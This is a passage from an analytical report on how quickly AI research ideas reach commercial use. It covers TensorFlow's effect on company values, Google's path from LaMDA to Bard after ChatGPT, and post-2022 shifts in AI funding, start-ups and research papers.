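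Rock then compared companies with more and fewer AI skills before and after the launch. He left out Google and controlled for each company's assets, its workers' education and, in most versions, their other technical skills. After the launch, having 1 percent more AI skills was associated with about 11 million dollars of additional market value. His estimates ranged from 7.2 to 11.2 million dollars across his main calculations.

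These figures depend heavily on the largest users of AI. When Rock removed the fifth of companies with the most AI skills, the estimate fell to a little over $3 million and was significant only at the 10 percent level. He also compared the AI companies with companies without AI skills, giving more weight to those whose value had moved similarly before the launch. With this method, he estimated a gain of about $1.6 billion for each of the 605 companies with any AI skills, and $14.3 billion for each of the 60 with skills in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

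The second figure multiplied by 60 is more than 850 billion dollars. It is hard to believe that one free library added that much value when it already had free competitors. Large technology companies may have gained value in those years for many other reasons, and the ones with deep-learning staff may have gained the most.

Rock accepts that something else could have happened at the same time. He argues only that AI skills suddenly became easier to acquire in late 2015, very probably with TensorFlow's help. LinkedIn members started adding deep-learning skills much faster around then, and he found no similar jump in the value of skills such as advertising or linear regression. Facebook released a competing library, PyTorch, in 2016, according to *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024), so the later quarters reflect more than one launch.

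Rock found no sign that the companies had become more productive. Among companies with similar assets and similarly educated workers, those with more AI skills did not have significantly higher revenue or value added (revenue minus the cost of materials). The test covered 2014 to 2017 as a whole and did not compare productivity before and after the launch. Still, if companies had quickly profited from many published methods, some increase should probably have appeared by the end of 2017. Investors seem to have been paying for profits they expected later.

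Rock's explanation is that investors expected AI specialists to become more plentiful and therefore cheaper. Suppose an AI project earns a company $10 million a year before it pays the 20 specialists who run the project. At $400,000 each, they cost $8 million and leave a profit of $2 million. If investors expect the cost to fall to $300,000 each, the expected profit doubles to $4 million, although the project hasn't changed.

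Now suppose the company has also shelved a second project, which would earn 7 million a year and need another 20 specialists. This project would have lost 1 million a year at the old salaries but would make 1 million at the new ones. The company's expected yearly profit rises from 2 million to 5 million. The share price would reflect only the total gain, of which two thirds comes from the existing project and one third from using the shelved idea.

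Rock thinks that both kinds of project became more valuable, but most of his evidence points to scarce assets that companies already had. The few companies that already used deep learning gained the most. He also scored each company by how well machine learning suited its employees' tasks. Companies with high scores did not gain value, which suggests that investors did not expect published methods to spread quickly to every company with suitable work. Towards the end of 2017, these companies began to lose value. Investors may have worried that they would have to make expensive changes to keep up with competitors.

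Tambe, using different data, found that investors valued spending on algorithms more highly at companies that had also adapted their workforces. This again suggests that the methods were worth little to a company without the right people and organisation.

Market value also sometimes doesn't reflect the use of an idea at all. If every company can adopt a method cheaply, competition may lead them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving share prices unchanged. The cucumber farmer's gain would not appear in Rock's data, because his farm isn't a listed company.

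### Measuring the wait itself

Kinect and TensorFlow both made ideas easier to try, but different people seem to have benefited. Kinect drew new authors into motion sensing, whereas the gains in market value after TensorFlow went mainly to companies that already had AI staff. A researcher with a cheap sensor can publish a paper without owning much else, but a company usually needs data, customers and engineers before a method earns any money. A launch could therefore quickly increase the number of people trying ideas while most of the profit went to established companies.

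Neither study recorded when a company first used a published idea, so neither can show whether the lag shortened. To test this for Kinect, researchers would need a list of motion-sensing methods published before November 2010, with the date each first appeared in a product, if it ever did. They would also need a similar list from a field Kinect did not affect.

TensorFlow allows a closer comparison, between methods that came ready-made in the library and similar methods that programmers still had to write themselves. Suppose there were 40 methods of each kind, and companies had used ten of each by the time of the launch. If they began using 12 of the remaining 30 ready-made methods within two years, but only six of the other 30, the launch would appear to have doubled the share adopted, from 20 to 40 percent. But Google probably included the most promising methods first, and companies might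 have adopted those sooner anyway. It would help to check whether companies were adopting both kinds at the same rate before the launch.

Researchers could get some of the dates from old versions of code. *An Empirical Study of Library Usage and Dependency in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2022) traces which libraries 1,484 open-source projects used over time, and shows PyTorch gaining users from 2019 as TensorFlow lost them. The same approach could show when a method first appeared in a project. But public projects are often experiments, and companies keep most of their product code private, so researchers would also have to ask the companies, as Mansfield did.

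Salary records would also help to test Rock's explanation, by showing whether AI specialists became cheaper to hire than they would otherwise have been. His argument depends on investors having expected this. Daily share prices would help by narrowing down the timing. *The Private Value of Open Source Innovation* estimates what a free software release is worth to the company behind it from that company's share price over the next three days. Applying this method to the companies that stood to *use* TensorFlow would exclude most other events of late 2015, although investors may have needed more than three days to work out what the launch meant for those companies.

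## Why did Google's chatbots reach the public only after ChatGPT?

Google seemed to have everything it needed for a public chatbot well before ChatGPT. Its researchers had published the transformer in 2017, and it had the engineers, data and computers. Its dated papers and posts about its progress also make it possible to measure the delay between research and product for this one company, which the Kinect and TensorFlow studies did not do.

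### From Meena to Gemini

In January 2020 Google described Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters built on a variant of the transformer. Paid raters judged whether each of its replies made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*). "That's nice" is a sensible reply to someone who says they love tennis, but it isn't specific, because it would suit dozens of other remarks. Averaged over the two questions, Meena scored 79 percent and people scored 86 percent. Google did not offer a public demonstration, because it was still working on safety and bias.

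Google announced a successor, LaMDA, on 18 May 2021 and said it looked forward to adding conversation features to Search, its voice assistant and its office software (Google, 2021). Fifteen months later, it began to let small groups of Americans try LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022). The app had three narrow demonstrations, including one in which people could talk with LaMDA only about dogs (Google, 2022).

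After ChatGPT, Google moved much faster. It announced a public chatbot called Bard in February 2023. In March, *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) invited people in the United States and Britain to sign up. Bard first ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. In December, Google announced the Gemini family of models and put one of them, Gemini Pro, into Bard the same day. It later renamed the chatbot Gemini.

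| Date | Event | Distance from ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer | About 5½ years before |
| 28 January 2020 | Google describes Meena | 1,037 days before |
| 18 May 2021 | Google announces LaMDA | 561 days before |
| 25 August 2022 | Small groups begin to test LaMDA | 97 days before |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | – |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard and opens it to chosen testers | 68 days after |
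| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard to a public waiting list | 111 days after |
| 6 December 2023 | Google announces Gemini and puts it into Bard | 371 days after |

Google opened Bard to the public about 22 months after announcing LaMDA, and less than four months after ChatGPT's release. It made Gemini Pro available to the public as soon as it announced the model.

The fall from 22 months to zero probably exaggerates the change, because the wait is measured from the date Google announces a model. If Google finishes a model in January and releases it in December, the measured wait is 11 months if it announces the model in January but zero if it waits until December, although customers get the model on the same date. After ChatGPT, Google had good commercial reasons not to announce a model until it had a product to go with it.

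Google had also been using the transformer all along. It had built BERT, one of its first transformer models, into Search to help interpret queries. But it had not released a chatbot that anyone could talk to about anything.

It is hard to know when Google would have released a chatbot to the public without ChatGPT. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired in 2022 after he publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient, said the company had planned a full release for the end of that year. If so, Bard came almost three months late, and ChatGPT did not speed it up. But *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes an interview that Zoubin Ghahramani, Google's vice president of research, gave in November 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT came out. He said that Google did not want to let people mass-produce material with its AI without any controls, at least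 "not at this stage". Because Ghahramani was a senior executive describing the company's position at the time, any release that Google still planned for 2022 was probably limited.

### What Google did in the first hundred days

Google's managers declared a "code red" in December 2022. New York Times reporters Grant and Metz, who obtained a memo and a recording, found that the company had reassigned people from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to develop and release AI products in time for a conference in May. In January Google announced about 12,000 job cuts, so it seems to have relied mostly on moving people rather than hiring.

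In March 2025, Wired published an investigation based on interviews with more than 50 current and former Google employees. According to Quartz's summary, Google gave its team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT. Sissie Hsiao, who led the work on Bard, said the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast". Bard opened 100 days after 11 December 2022, which fits well with a Deccan Herald report that a panel of senior executives met to review Google's AI plans less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out.

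Google also proposed a "green lane" to make product approval easier by shortening the review of possible harms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). According to a slide presentation described in Deccan Herald, Google prioritized accuracy and safety for a version of Search with a chatbot. For other products, it would try to curb hate, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them.

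None of these steps required a scientific discovery. Google changed who worked on the chatbot and how much risk it would accept, and it launched a version of a model it had announced in 2021. This is fairly direct evidence that a commercial shock can prompt a company to use an idea it already has, and it is stronger than the dates alone because the memo, the slides and the employees all connect Google's decisions to ChatGPT.

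### Why Google had held back

The most obvious commercial reason was advertising, which brought in more than 80 percent of Google's revenue in 2021. A person who gets a complete answer from a chatbot has less reason to click on an ad. For years, employees had sent memos proposing chat features for Search, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, but they also understood that a single answer would leave less room for ads. Google's behavior largely fits this explanation, known as the replacement effect, since the company had a working prototype and launched it soon after a rival moved. Even then, Google kept Bard separate from Search and gave Bard a button that sent people to Search to check its answers.

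The loss of search revenue that Google's executives feared had not appeared by late 2025. Big Technology reports that Google's search revenue rose 15 percent in the third quarter of 2025, to $56.56 billion, even as ChatGPT reached 800 million users. By May 2026 Google was redesigning its main search box to allow longer, chatbot-style conversations, according to Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* (2026). These results show that the fear was exaggerated, at least so far, but executives could still have held it in 2021, when nobody had tried combining chatbots and search on a large scale.

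Google's executives instead attributed the delay to the risk that wrong or offensive answers would harm its reputation. At a staff meeting in December 2022, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity with LaMDA. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI work, replied that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup", according to Entrepreneur. Dean may have been making excuses, because ChatGPT had already embarrassed the company. Ghahramani gave a similar answer a few weeks earlier, before ChatGPT had embarrassed Google, although any executive would rather talk about responsibility than about protecting ads.

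Meta, the owner of Facebook, had no large search business to protect, yet it was also cautious. It released its BlenderBot chatbot three months before ChatGPT, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said the public found it boring "because it was made safe". If a user asked about religion, for example, the chatbot changed the subject. In November 2022 Meta withdrew another AI tool, Galactica, after three days of criticism. Worry about reputation can therefore make a large company hold back even when search ads aren't at stake. But Meta did release its chatbot to the public, while Google confined LaMDA to a small test, so the threat to Search may have made Google more cautious than Meta.

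Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, combined the two reasons. She argued that Google had lacked a strong enough business incentive to risk its reputation, and that ChatGPT may have created one by threatening Google's main business. Suppose a chatbot would earn Google $1 billion but has a one in five chance of causing a scandal that costs $10 billion. The expected cost of a scandal is $2 billion, more than the chatbot would earn, so Google doesn't release it. If a rival's chatbot will take $3 billion of Google's profits unless Google releases its own, then releasing it is worth 1 + 3 − 2, or $2 billion, so Google does, even though a scandal is just as likely as before.

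Gebru's account fits the evidence best because it explains why Google became willing to take a risk that had barely changed. It also makes it less likely that objections from safety staff were the main obstacle, since Gebru said that people who warned of harms had never had much power at Google and were lucky to be invited to a meeting. Other employees complained that the safety process kept new technology from becoming a product, but they blamed this partly on managers' fear of bad publicity.

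The cost of running the chatbot also mattered, though probably less. LaMDA had up to 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. *LaMDA* (Cheng and Thoppilan, 2022) explains that the model wrote several possible replies to each message, threw out those that scored badly on safety, and sent the best of the rest. Writing ten replies takes roughly ten times as much computing as writing one. Google's *An important next step on our AI journey* says the company chose a smaller LaMDA for Bard because it needed much less computing power and could therefore serve more people. Cost was a good reason not to answer every Google search with the full LaMDA, but Google could have offered a smaller model to a waiting list in 2022, as it did in 2023.

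Google may also have doubted that people wanted a general chatbot. In 2020 Adiwardana and Luong suggested that Meena's successors might play characters in films and video games or help people practise foreign languages, but did not mention answering questions or writing essays. The Register (2020) called the practical uses of such chatbots "still pretty questionable". After ChatGPT's launch, Dean told staff that it "really strikes a need that people seem to have", according to 9to5Google (2022).

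Some Google employees had long thought chat was the obvious next step for Search. Others had left to start their own companies, including Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper and co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI. ChatGPT probably had a demonstration effect on Google's executives by revealing that demand for chatbots was larger than they had thought. The poor response to BlenderBot three months before ChatGPT had given them little reason to expect so much demand.

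### Was LaMDA good enough?

Whether Google held back a usable idea depends on whether LaMDA was ready for the public in 2021. If it still made too many mistakes, the delay was ordinary product development.

LaMDA's early results were mixed. Cheng and Thoppilan, who described the work as very early, reported in January 2022 that LaMDA was still worse than people at avoiding harmful replies and at making claims that reliable sources supported. Making the model bigger improved its conversation but did not by itself seem to make it safer. The novelist Robin Sloan, who tested a writing assistant built on LaMDA, found it impressive at first and then disappointing in "a thousand little ways". But the public wanted ChatGPT even though Sloan didn't think it was close to a human writer either.

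Bard's early problems support the view that the product was unfinished. Google's advertisement for Bard contained a wrong answer. When employees tested Bard before its public opening, one called it "a pathological liar", and another said its advice on landing a plane would often lead to a crash, according to Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Google launched it anyway. Bard used a smaller version of LaMDA to save computing power, so the full model might have made fewer of these errors.

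Google took about a year to beat the model behind the original ChatGPT. *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini* (Hsiao, 2023) reported, 371 days after ChatGPT's launch, that Gemini Pro outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on six of eight standard tests. If Google had been holding back an equally good product, it would presumably have released it sooner. ChatGPT's launch therefore led Google to release a prototype within four months, but a competitive product took new work.

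Keeping LaMDA from the public may have kept it from improving. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, thought that ChatGPT's technology was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's. He said OpenAI's advantage was that it had released its models and spent two years collecting people's reactions to them. At Character.AI, engagement rose by more than 30 percent the first time Shazeer used feedback from users. Google wanted feedback too, but a test in which people talk about dogs shows little about what they would ask a general chatbot.

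So LaMDA was only partly slack. Google could have opened a limited chatbot to the public in 2022, with warnings and a waiting list, and it would have been about as good as early Bard. It is less clear that this would have been profitable, which the definition of slack requires. A faulty free chatbot with no ads would have lost money at first, and its main value would have been the feedback.

### OpenAI's own code red

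Three years later, the positions had reversed. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and its parent company, Alphabet, had gained nearly $1 trillion in market value since mid-October, according to Fortune (2025). In early December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared his own "code red". Goldman (2025) reports that Altman promised in a memo to release a new reasoning model the following week and said it beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests. Altman also wrote that ChatGPT still needed major improvements.

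Training and testing a leading model takes more than a week, so OpenAI must have had the model nearly ready before the memo. The code red could have brought the release forward by days or weeks, but it did not cause OpenAI to build the model. In 2022, by contrast, Google was still running a restricted test of a chatbot it had announced 18 months earlier. OpenAI was already releasing new models frequently and had no search business that gave it a reason to wait.

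OpenAI needed people to improve ChatGPT, and dozens of its top researchers had recently left for competitors. A company in that position can speed up one project mainly by slowing down others. Suppose it has 100 engineers working on its chatbot and 100 on shopping tools, and each group puts ten published ideas into use every year. If 50 engineers move from shopping to the chatbot and everyone stays equally productive, the chatbot group will use 15 ideas a year and the shopping group five. Someone looking only at the chatbot would see the number of ideas used rise by half, even though the company still uses 20 a year.

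Google moved people between projects in 2022 as well, so its faster work on Bard may have delayed other products. But it also relaxed its rules, which could have let it release finished work without taking engineers from other projects. Measuring how much each change contributed would require dated records of all of Google's AI projects, including those that lost staff to Bard.

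## Where did money, people and papers go after ChatGPT?

Google built Bard partly by taking staff from other projects. A growing industry can also use new money and new people to start projects without stopping old ones. AI grew after November 2022, but some of that growth had begun years earlier and some didn't begin until 2024. A rise is evidence that ChatGPT had an effect only if it departs from the pre-launch trend about when an effect would be expected.

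### Funding for AI companies

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's HAI institute, gives yearly private investment, such as venture capital, in AI companies that have raised more than 1.5 million dollars. *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart from the American investment company Vanguard, shows the yearly capital spending of the largest cloud companies. Most of that spending now goes into data centres.

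| Year | Private investment in AI companies | Change | Capital spending of large cloud companies | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $145 billion | – | $131 billion | +35% |
| 2022 | $113 billion | −22% | $159 billion | +21% |
| 2023 | $104 billion | −8% | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $151 billion | +45% | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $345 billion | +128% | $416 billion | +73% |

Both series fell in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT. Private investment did not pass its 2021 peak until 2024. Anyone who saw only these totals would date the boom to 2024.

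Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and investors put less money into start-ups of almost every kind. ChatGPT could therefore have brought AI companies much more money than they would otherwise have received, even if their total funding did not rise. Suppose AI companies and other start-ups each raise 100 billion dollars in 2022, and in 2023 the AI companies raise 92 billion and the others 60 billion. AI funding has fallen by 8 billion and other funding by 40 billion, so a difference-in-differences comparison puts the effect of the launch at plus 32 billion.

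*AI as a Signal*, a master's thesis, makes a similar comparison using a large sample of start-ups. It found no broad surge in funding after the transformer paper of 2017, but a strong response to ChatGPT, mostly in later funding rounds. The thesis attributes the difference to investors understanding a chatbot more easily than a technical paper. Another possible explanation is that in 2017 the transformer was mainly a better way to translate, so investors had few new products to back. Either explanation fits a demonstration effect. The result fits less well with the idea that hot markets fund risky experiments, since later rounds mostly go to companies that already have something to sell. One master's thesis is modest evidence, but it helps explain how investors could have reacted strongly to ChatGPT while total funding fell.

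By 2025 the money was going mainly to companies whose business was close to ChatGPT's. Companies working on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, received 170.9 billion dollars that year, more than three times as much as in 2024. Based on those figures, funding for all other AI companies grew by at most 84 percent. A few companies took much of the total. OpenAI's 40-billion-dollar round alone equals nearly a quarter of the 2025 figure for generative AI.

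Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic spend much of this money on computing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent 433 million dollars on computing and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly 10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

### Data centres and training runs

Capital spending by the large cloud companies grew by about 28 percent a year from 2020 to 2022. At that rate it would have reached 261 billion dollars in 2024 and 334 billion in 2025. Actual spending was below this trend in 2024 and 25 percent above it in 2025. Vanguard's figure for 2026, 777 billion dollars, is 82 percent above the trend. So spending broke with its earlier trend, but about two years after ChatGPT. The trend is a rough guide, because it covers only three years, during a pandemic in which Amazon was also building warehouses rapidly.

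Other figures make the response look faster. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* reports that capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown by 70 percent a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that they spent 156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, almost exactly what the trend predicted. But Epoch AI starts its trend with GPT-4, in 2023, when spending was low, and the starting year greatly affects the growth rate. In Vanguard's series, spending grew by 64 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, but by 38 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Because Epoch AI's trend begins after ChatGPT's release, it also can't show whether ChatGPT changed the growth rate.

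The companies reacted at very different times. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, a blog post by a writer who has followed these figures for ten years, reports that Microsoft spent 45 percent more in 2023, while Meta and Amazon's cloud business cut their spending. Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and saw the demand for ChatGPT first, although it may have planned some of the spending before the launch. Google reassigned staff within weeks of its "code red" but took more than a year to speed up construction. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centres take about two years to build.

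Total capital spending was flat in 2023, which makes companies' response to ChatGPT look later than it was. New AI computing capacity grew sixfold that year, partly because Nvidia's new chip, the H100, was better and probably also because companies bought AI chips instead of other equipment. Meta, for example, redirected its spending to AI in the same year it cut the total.

Growth in training compute did not visibly change when ChatGPT launched. Epoch AI estimates that compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. A single average for the whole period could hide a modest change, such as from 4.5-fold to 5.5-fold, but a large change should be easy to see.

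ChatGPT may still have mattered, because the trend became expensive to continue. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, which multiplies them more than 500-fold in five years. Without new investors and customers, companies might have run out of money for larger models in 2023 or 2024. The launch could have kept an existing trend going, which would be consistent with the data.

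### New firms

A founder can act much faster than a company that builds data centres. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, compared American industries where AI can do much of the work with industries where it can do less. They measured this exposure using requests people made to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in December 2024. They matched the requests to about 19,000 work tasks, grouped the tasks into occupations, and averaged across the occupations in each industry.

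After ChatGPT's release, start-up formation rose by 20 percent in highly exposed industries relative to the others. The difference was statistically significant by the first quarter of 2023 and kept growing. That is very fast, but one of the data sources counts applications for the tax number that American employers need, which a founder can request long before opening for business.

The exposure measure dates from two years after the launch, which is a weakness. If many new software firms appeared in an industry and started using Claude, the boom itself would make that industry look more exposed. The problem is less serious because Bena and colleagues found that two other exposure scores, which don't depend on who uses Claude, rank industries in much the same order.

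Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, found a smaller increase. They studied the kind of start-up that venture capitalists fund, and treated each industry in each American state as a separate market. More exposed markets had 6 percent more new start-ups after ChatGPT. Venture capital firms that had invested more in such markets made 7 percent more investments, and their average first investment was 12 percent smaller. Experimenting seems to have become cheaper, since investors can test more companies with the same money.

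They also followed 94,789 start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021. A start-up whose tasks were all exposed to AI would have cut its staff by 8 percent, but the average one had 31 percent of its tasks exposed, which implies a cut of about 2.5 percent. The cuts began within two quarters of the launch, and before the launch exposed start-ups had not been shrinking relative to others. ChatGPT therefore seems to have changed how small companies worked almost at once, before the money for data centres came.

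*AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) divided China into cells of about five square kilometres and used more than 12 million company registrations from 2021 to 2024. It compared cells where somebody had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019 with other cells in the same city. After ChatGPT's release, the cells with AI patents gained about five more new firms per quarter than the others. This adds up to about 51,000 firms per quarter, or 6 percent of all new firms in China. The whole increase came from small firms, and fewer large ones entered.

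China also lifted most of its pandemic restrictions in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's launch. Comparing cells within one city removes effects shared by the whole city, but office districts may have recovered differently from other areas, and they probably have more AI patents too. Cai and colleagues repeated the comparison with patents outside AI and the effect largely vanished, which is good evidence against uneven recovery as the explanation. The 6 percent figure is less certain, because a founder who registers in a cell with AI patents instead of the one next to it widens the gap between the cells by two firms without adding any to China's total.

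### Higher demand or lower costs?

ChatGPT showed founders that people wanted AI products, and it also gave them a cheap assistant that could write code, advertisements and business plans. Suppose a founder expects an online tutoring company to bring in 100,000 dollars a year and cost 110,000, so she doesn't start it. If customers now want tutoring by AI, she might expect it to bring in 125,000. If a chatbot does some of the programming, her costs might fall to 90,000. Either change alone would lead her to start the company, and the official statistics would show one new firm either way.

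Only the first case is a response to higher demand for AI. In the second, AI makes other businesses cheaper to run, somewhat as TensorFlow made neural networks cheaper to build. The difference matters because a founder with lower costs may open an online shop for garden furniture, which doesn't require any unused research idea.

Comparing more and less exposed industries does not separate the two effects. Chatbots can do much of the work in marketing, for example, which makes it an equally good industry for saving money on staff and for selling AI products. Exposure measures both, so we need other evidence to show which one motivated the founders.

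Part of that evidence supports demand as the explanation. Bena and colleagues find that a growing share of new firms in exposed industries sold a product built on AI, rather than using AI to run an ordinary business. Better models could also explain some of the increase, since GPT-4 made products possible that the first ChatGPT could not support.

The Chinese results are more consistent with an explanation based on costs. The new firms had fewer shareholders, smaller founding teams and a larger share of first-time founders, and the largest increases were in industries such as retail and business services. We would expect these founders and businesses to benefit most from a cheap assistant.

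Launching digital products had also begun to get easier before ChatGPT. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that helps programmers write code, became publicly available in June 2022. Cao and Bhatia (2025), in *How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, use that release to study Product Hunt, a website where founders present new digital products. First launches rose by 42 percent more in categories where founders used generative AI heavily, and the typical time to launch fell. The increase in launches was twice as large among founders without management experience. On average, the new ventures were no more likely to raise venture capital.

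The shorter time to launch is related to the lag between research and use, but it measures how long founders take to build a product, regardless of how old the underlying research is. None of the four teams recorded which research ideas the new firms used. If a thousand start-ups rent the same model from OpenAI, the number of AI companies rises by a thousand, but the ideas in that model were already in use.

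### Researchers were already moving

A company that wants to use recent research often needs people who understand it. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) followed the careers of about 150,000 computer scientists. Between 2005 and 2020, the share of new PhDs who joined Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM rose from 5 to 11 percent. The share working in universities three years after graduation fell from 61 to 47 percent.

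AI specialists moved into industry even more strongly. According to an earlier edition of the AI Index, cited by Zhao and colleagues, the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 40.9 percent in 2011 to 70.7 percent in 2022, while the share hired by universities fell from 41.6 percent to 20 percent. ChatGPT can't have caused this shift, because nearly all of it happened before the launch.

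It is harder to tell whether the move sped up after ChatGPT. The career data of Miserocchi and colleagues end in 2023, and the six companies they cover do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, which have hired many researchers since. Papers are a rough substitute. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, sorted AI papers by where their authors worked. Multiplying the number of company papers by their average number of authors gives about 3,400 authorships in 2021, 4,400 in 2022 and 20,100 in 2025. Authorships therefore grew 29 percent in the year before ChatGPT and an average of 66 percent a year over the next three years.

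Growth in university authorships also sped up, from 27 percent to 51 percent a year, so company research seems to have grown only somewhat faster than research in general. The figures are weak evidence about hiring because they count a researcher once for every paper and leave out company researchers who publish nothing. Some company papers also list so many authors that they pull the average up.

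Miserocchi and colleagues showed that a paper can lead a company to its author. They studied people who first submitted work to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020, and compared accepted authors with rejected authors whose papers had received similar ratings. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. These researchers could have brought their methods with them, but nobody checked whether the companies used them. Researchers were already moving to industry this way long before ChatGPT.

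### A jump in papers

Researchers post many of their papers on arXiv, a public website, before a journal or conference accepts them. Maganur and Kejriwal counted 12,520 papers in its AI category in 2021, 14,805 in 2022 and 44,832 in 2025. The 2025 count was 83 percent higher than the total of about 24,500 that would have resulted if growth had continued at the 2022 rate of 18 percent.

One year of growth is weak evidence of a trend, and 2022 may have been unusually slow. Comparing papers by subject is a better test, because ChatGPT should have affected research on language more than research on images. Many papers in the AI category have another field as their main subject. The table compares the three largest of these fields with the whole category.

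| Growth over the previous year | All AI papers | Machine learning | Language | Computer vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 18% | 16% | 20% | 26% |
| 2023 | 48% | 32% | 92% | 48% |
| 2024 | 51% | 37% | 59% | 45% |
| 2025 | 36% | 32% | 15% | 27% |

In 2022 the three fields grew at similar rates. In 2023 the number of language papers nearly doubled, while growth in the other two fields sped up much less. By 2025 language was growing the slowest of the three. The timing and subject of the 2023 jump are consistent with an effect from ChatGPT, although GPT-4 and LLaMA, released soon afterwards, may have contributed.

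As with start-ups, the growth in AI papers is hard to attribute to demand alone, because ChatGPT made AI a more attractive subject and also helped people write papers. Maganur and Kejriwal cite estimates that language models helped to prepare more than 10 percent of recent papers in some venues. A writing assistant should help researchers in all three fields, though, so it explains the general increase better than the extra growth in language papers. Some researchers may also have started adding the AI label to work they would once have filed only under another subject.

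The jump in papers is weak evidence of how quickly firms use them, but it is large enough to distort the backward lag badly. With a constant take-up rate of one sixth a year, the ideas firms begin to use would eventually average three years old if papers grew by 18 percent a year, but 1.8 years old if papers grew by 48 percent a year.

Universities and companies did not start writing more of these papers together. Maganur and Kejriwal computed an index by dividing the share of papers with authors from both sides by the share expected if authors chose co-authors at random. If chance would produce 60 percent mixed papers and the real share is 18 percent, the index is 0.3. The index mostly stayed between 0.23 and 0.37 from 2021 to 2025. Filling in missing employers raised it by about 0.1 but left it far below one.

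A low index is expected, because people mostly write with colleagues. The lack of a lasting rise after ChatGPT is more informative. Companies can use university research without writing papers with the researchers who produced it. But they may have to be quick, because Zhao and colleagues found that since 2018, research topics in language processing had begun to change noticeably within three years. A company that waited longer would often find that researchers had moved on to other topics.

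### Did company laboratories publish less?

Companies as a group kept publishing. Papers written only by company researchers made up 5.8 percent of the AI category in 2021, 5.6 percent in 2022 and 5.8 percent in 2025. Maganur and Kejriwal could not identify the employers for about a third of papers. When they assigned these papers in the proportions found in hand-checked samples, the company share was about 9 percent in each of the three years.

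This steady share covers thousands of companies, and it doesn't measure what the papers leave out. When OpenAI published its report on GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Google's Jeff Dean had told researchers that February that they could share papers only after Google had turned the work into products. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, held back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. These examples come from only two companies, though their ideas are among those that matter most.

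If leading laboratories publish later, the lag between publication and use can seem to shrink, just as Google's wait looks shorter when it announces a model later. A shorter lag after 2022 is therefore more convincing evidence of faster use for ideas that universities published, or for ideas already in print before ChatGPT.

Long before these policies, researchers were publishing less after moving to industry. Miserocchi and colleagues compared people who moved to the six large companies with people who took permanent-track university jobs. After five years, those in the companies published 57 percent fewer papers relative to the university group. The drop was 46 percent for AI papers and 65 percent for the rest of computer science. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that these moves deprive the public of about 1,050 AI papers a year and almost 2,000 in other areas.

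That estimate may be too high, because some researchers publish more than usual just before they move, to get hired. The people who moved also produced more of the most highly cited AI papers than before, so the loss of important ideas is probably smaller than the loss of papers. But researchers who stop publishing usually keep working, so some of what companies know has never been published. The new restrictions at OpenAI and Google probably increased the amount of unpublished knowledge.

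### Which trends changed at the launch?

Companies' statements about AI are a poor guide to the timing. In *AI Broke Out Three Different Ways*, Poleg compared the number of American annual reports containing the words "artificial intelligence" with the numbers of AI papers and of programmers' questions about machine learning. Mentions in annual reports surged only after the other two had diverged. Money, firms, people and papers are better guides, though they did not all change together.

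| Series | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Break at the launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment | Fell in 2022 | Fell in 2023, rose quickly from 2024 | Not in the total; probably relative to other start-ups |
| Capital spending | Grew about 28% a year | Flat in 2023, above the old trend from 2025 | Only at Microsoft; later elsewhere |
| Training compute | Grew about fivefold a year | Same rate | No |
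| New firms in exposed industries and places | No earlier divergence in the Chinese data | More new firms in the United States and China | Yes, from early 2023 |
| PhDs moving to industry | Rising since at least 2005 | Too few data | Unknown |
| AI papers | Grew 18% in 2022 | Grew 48% in 2023 | Yes, most clearly for language |
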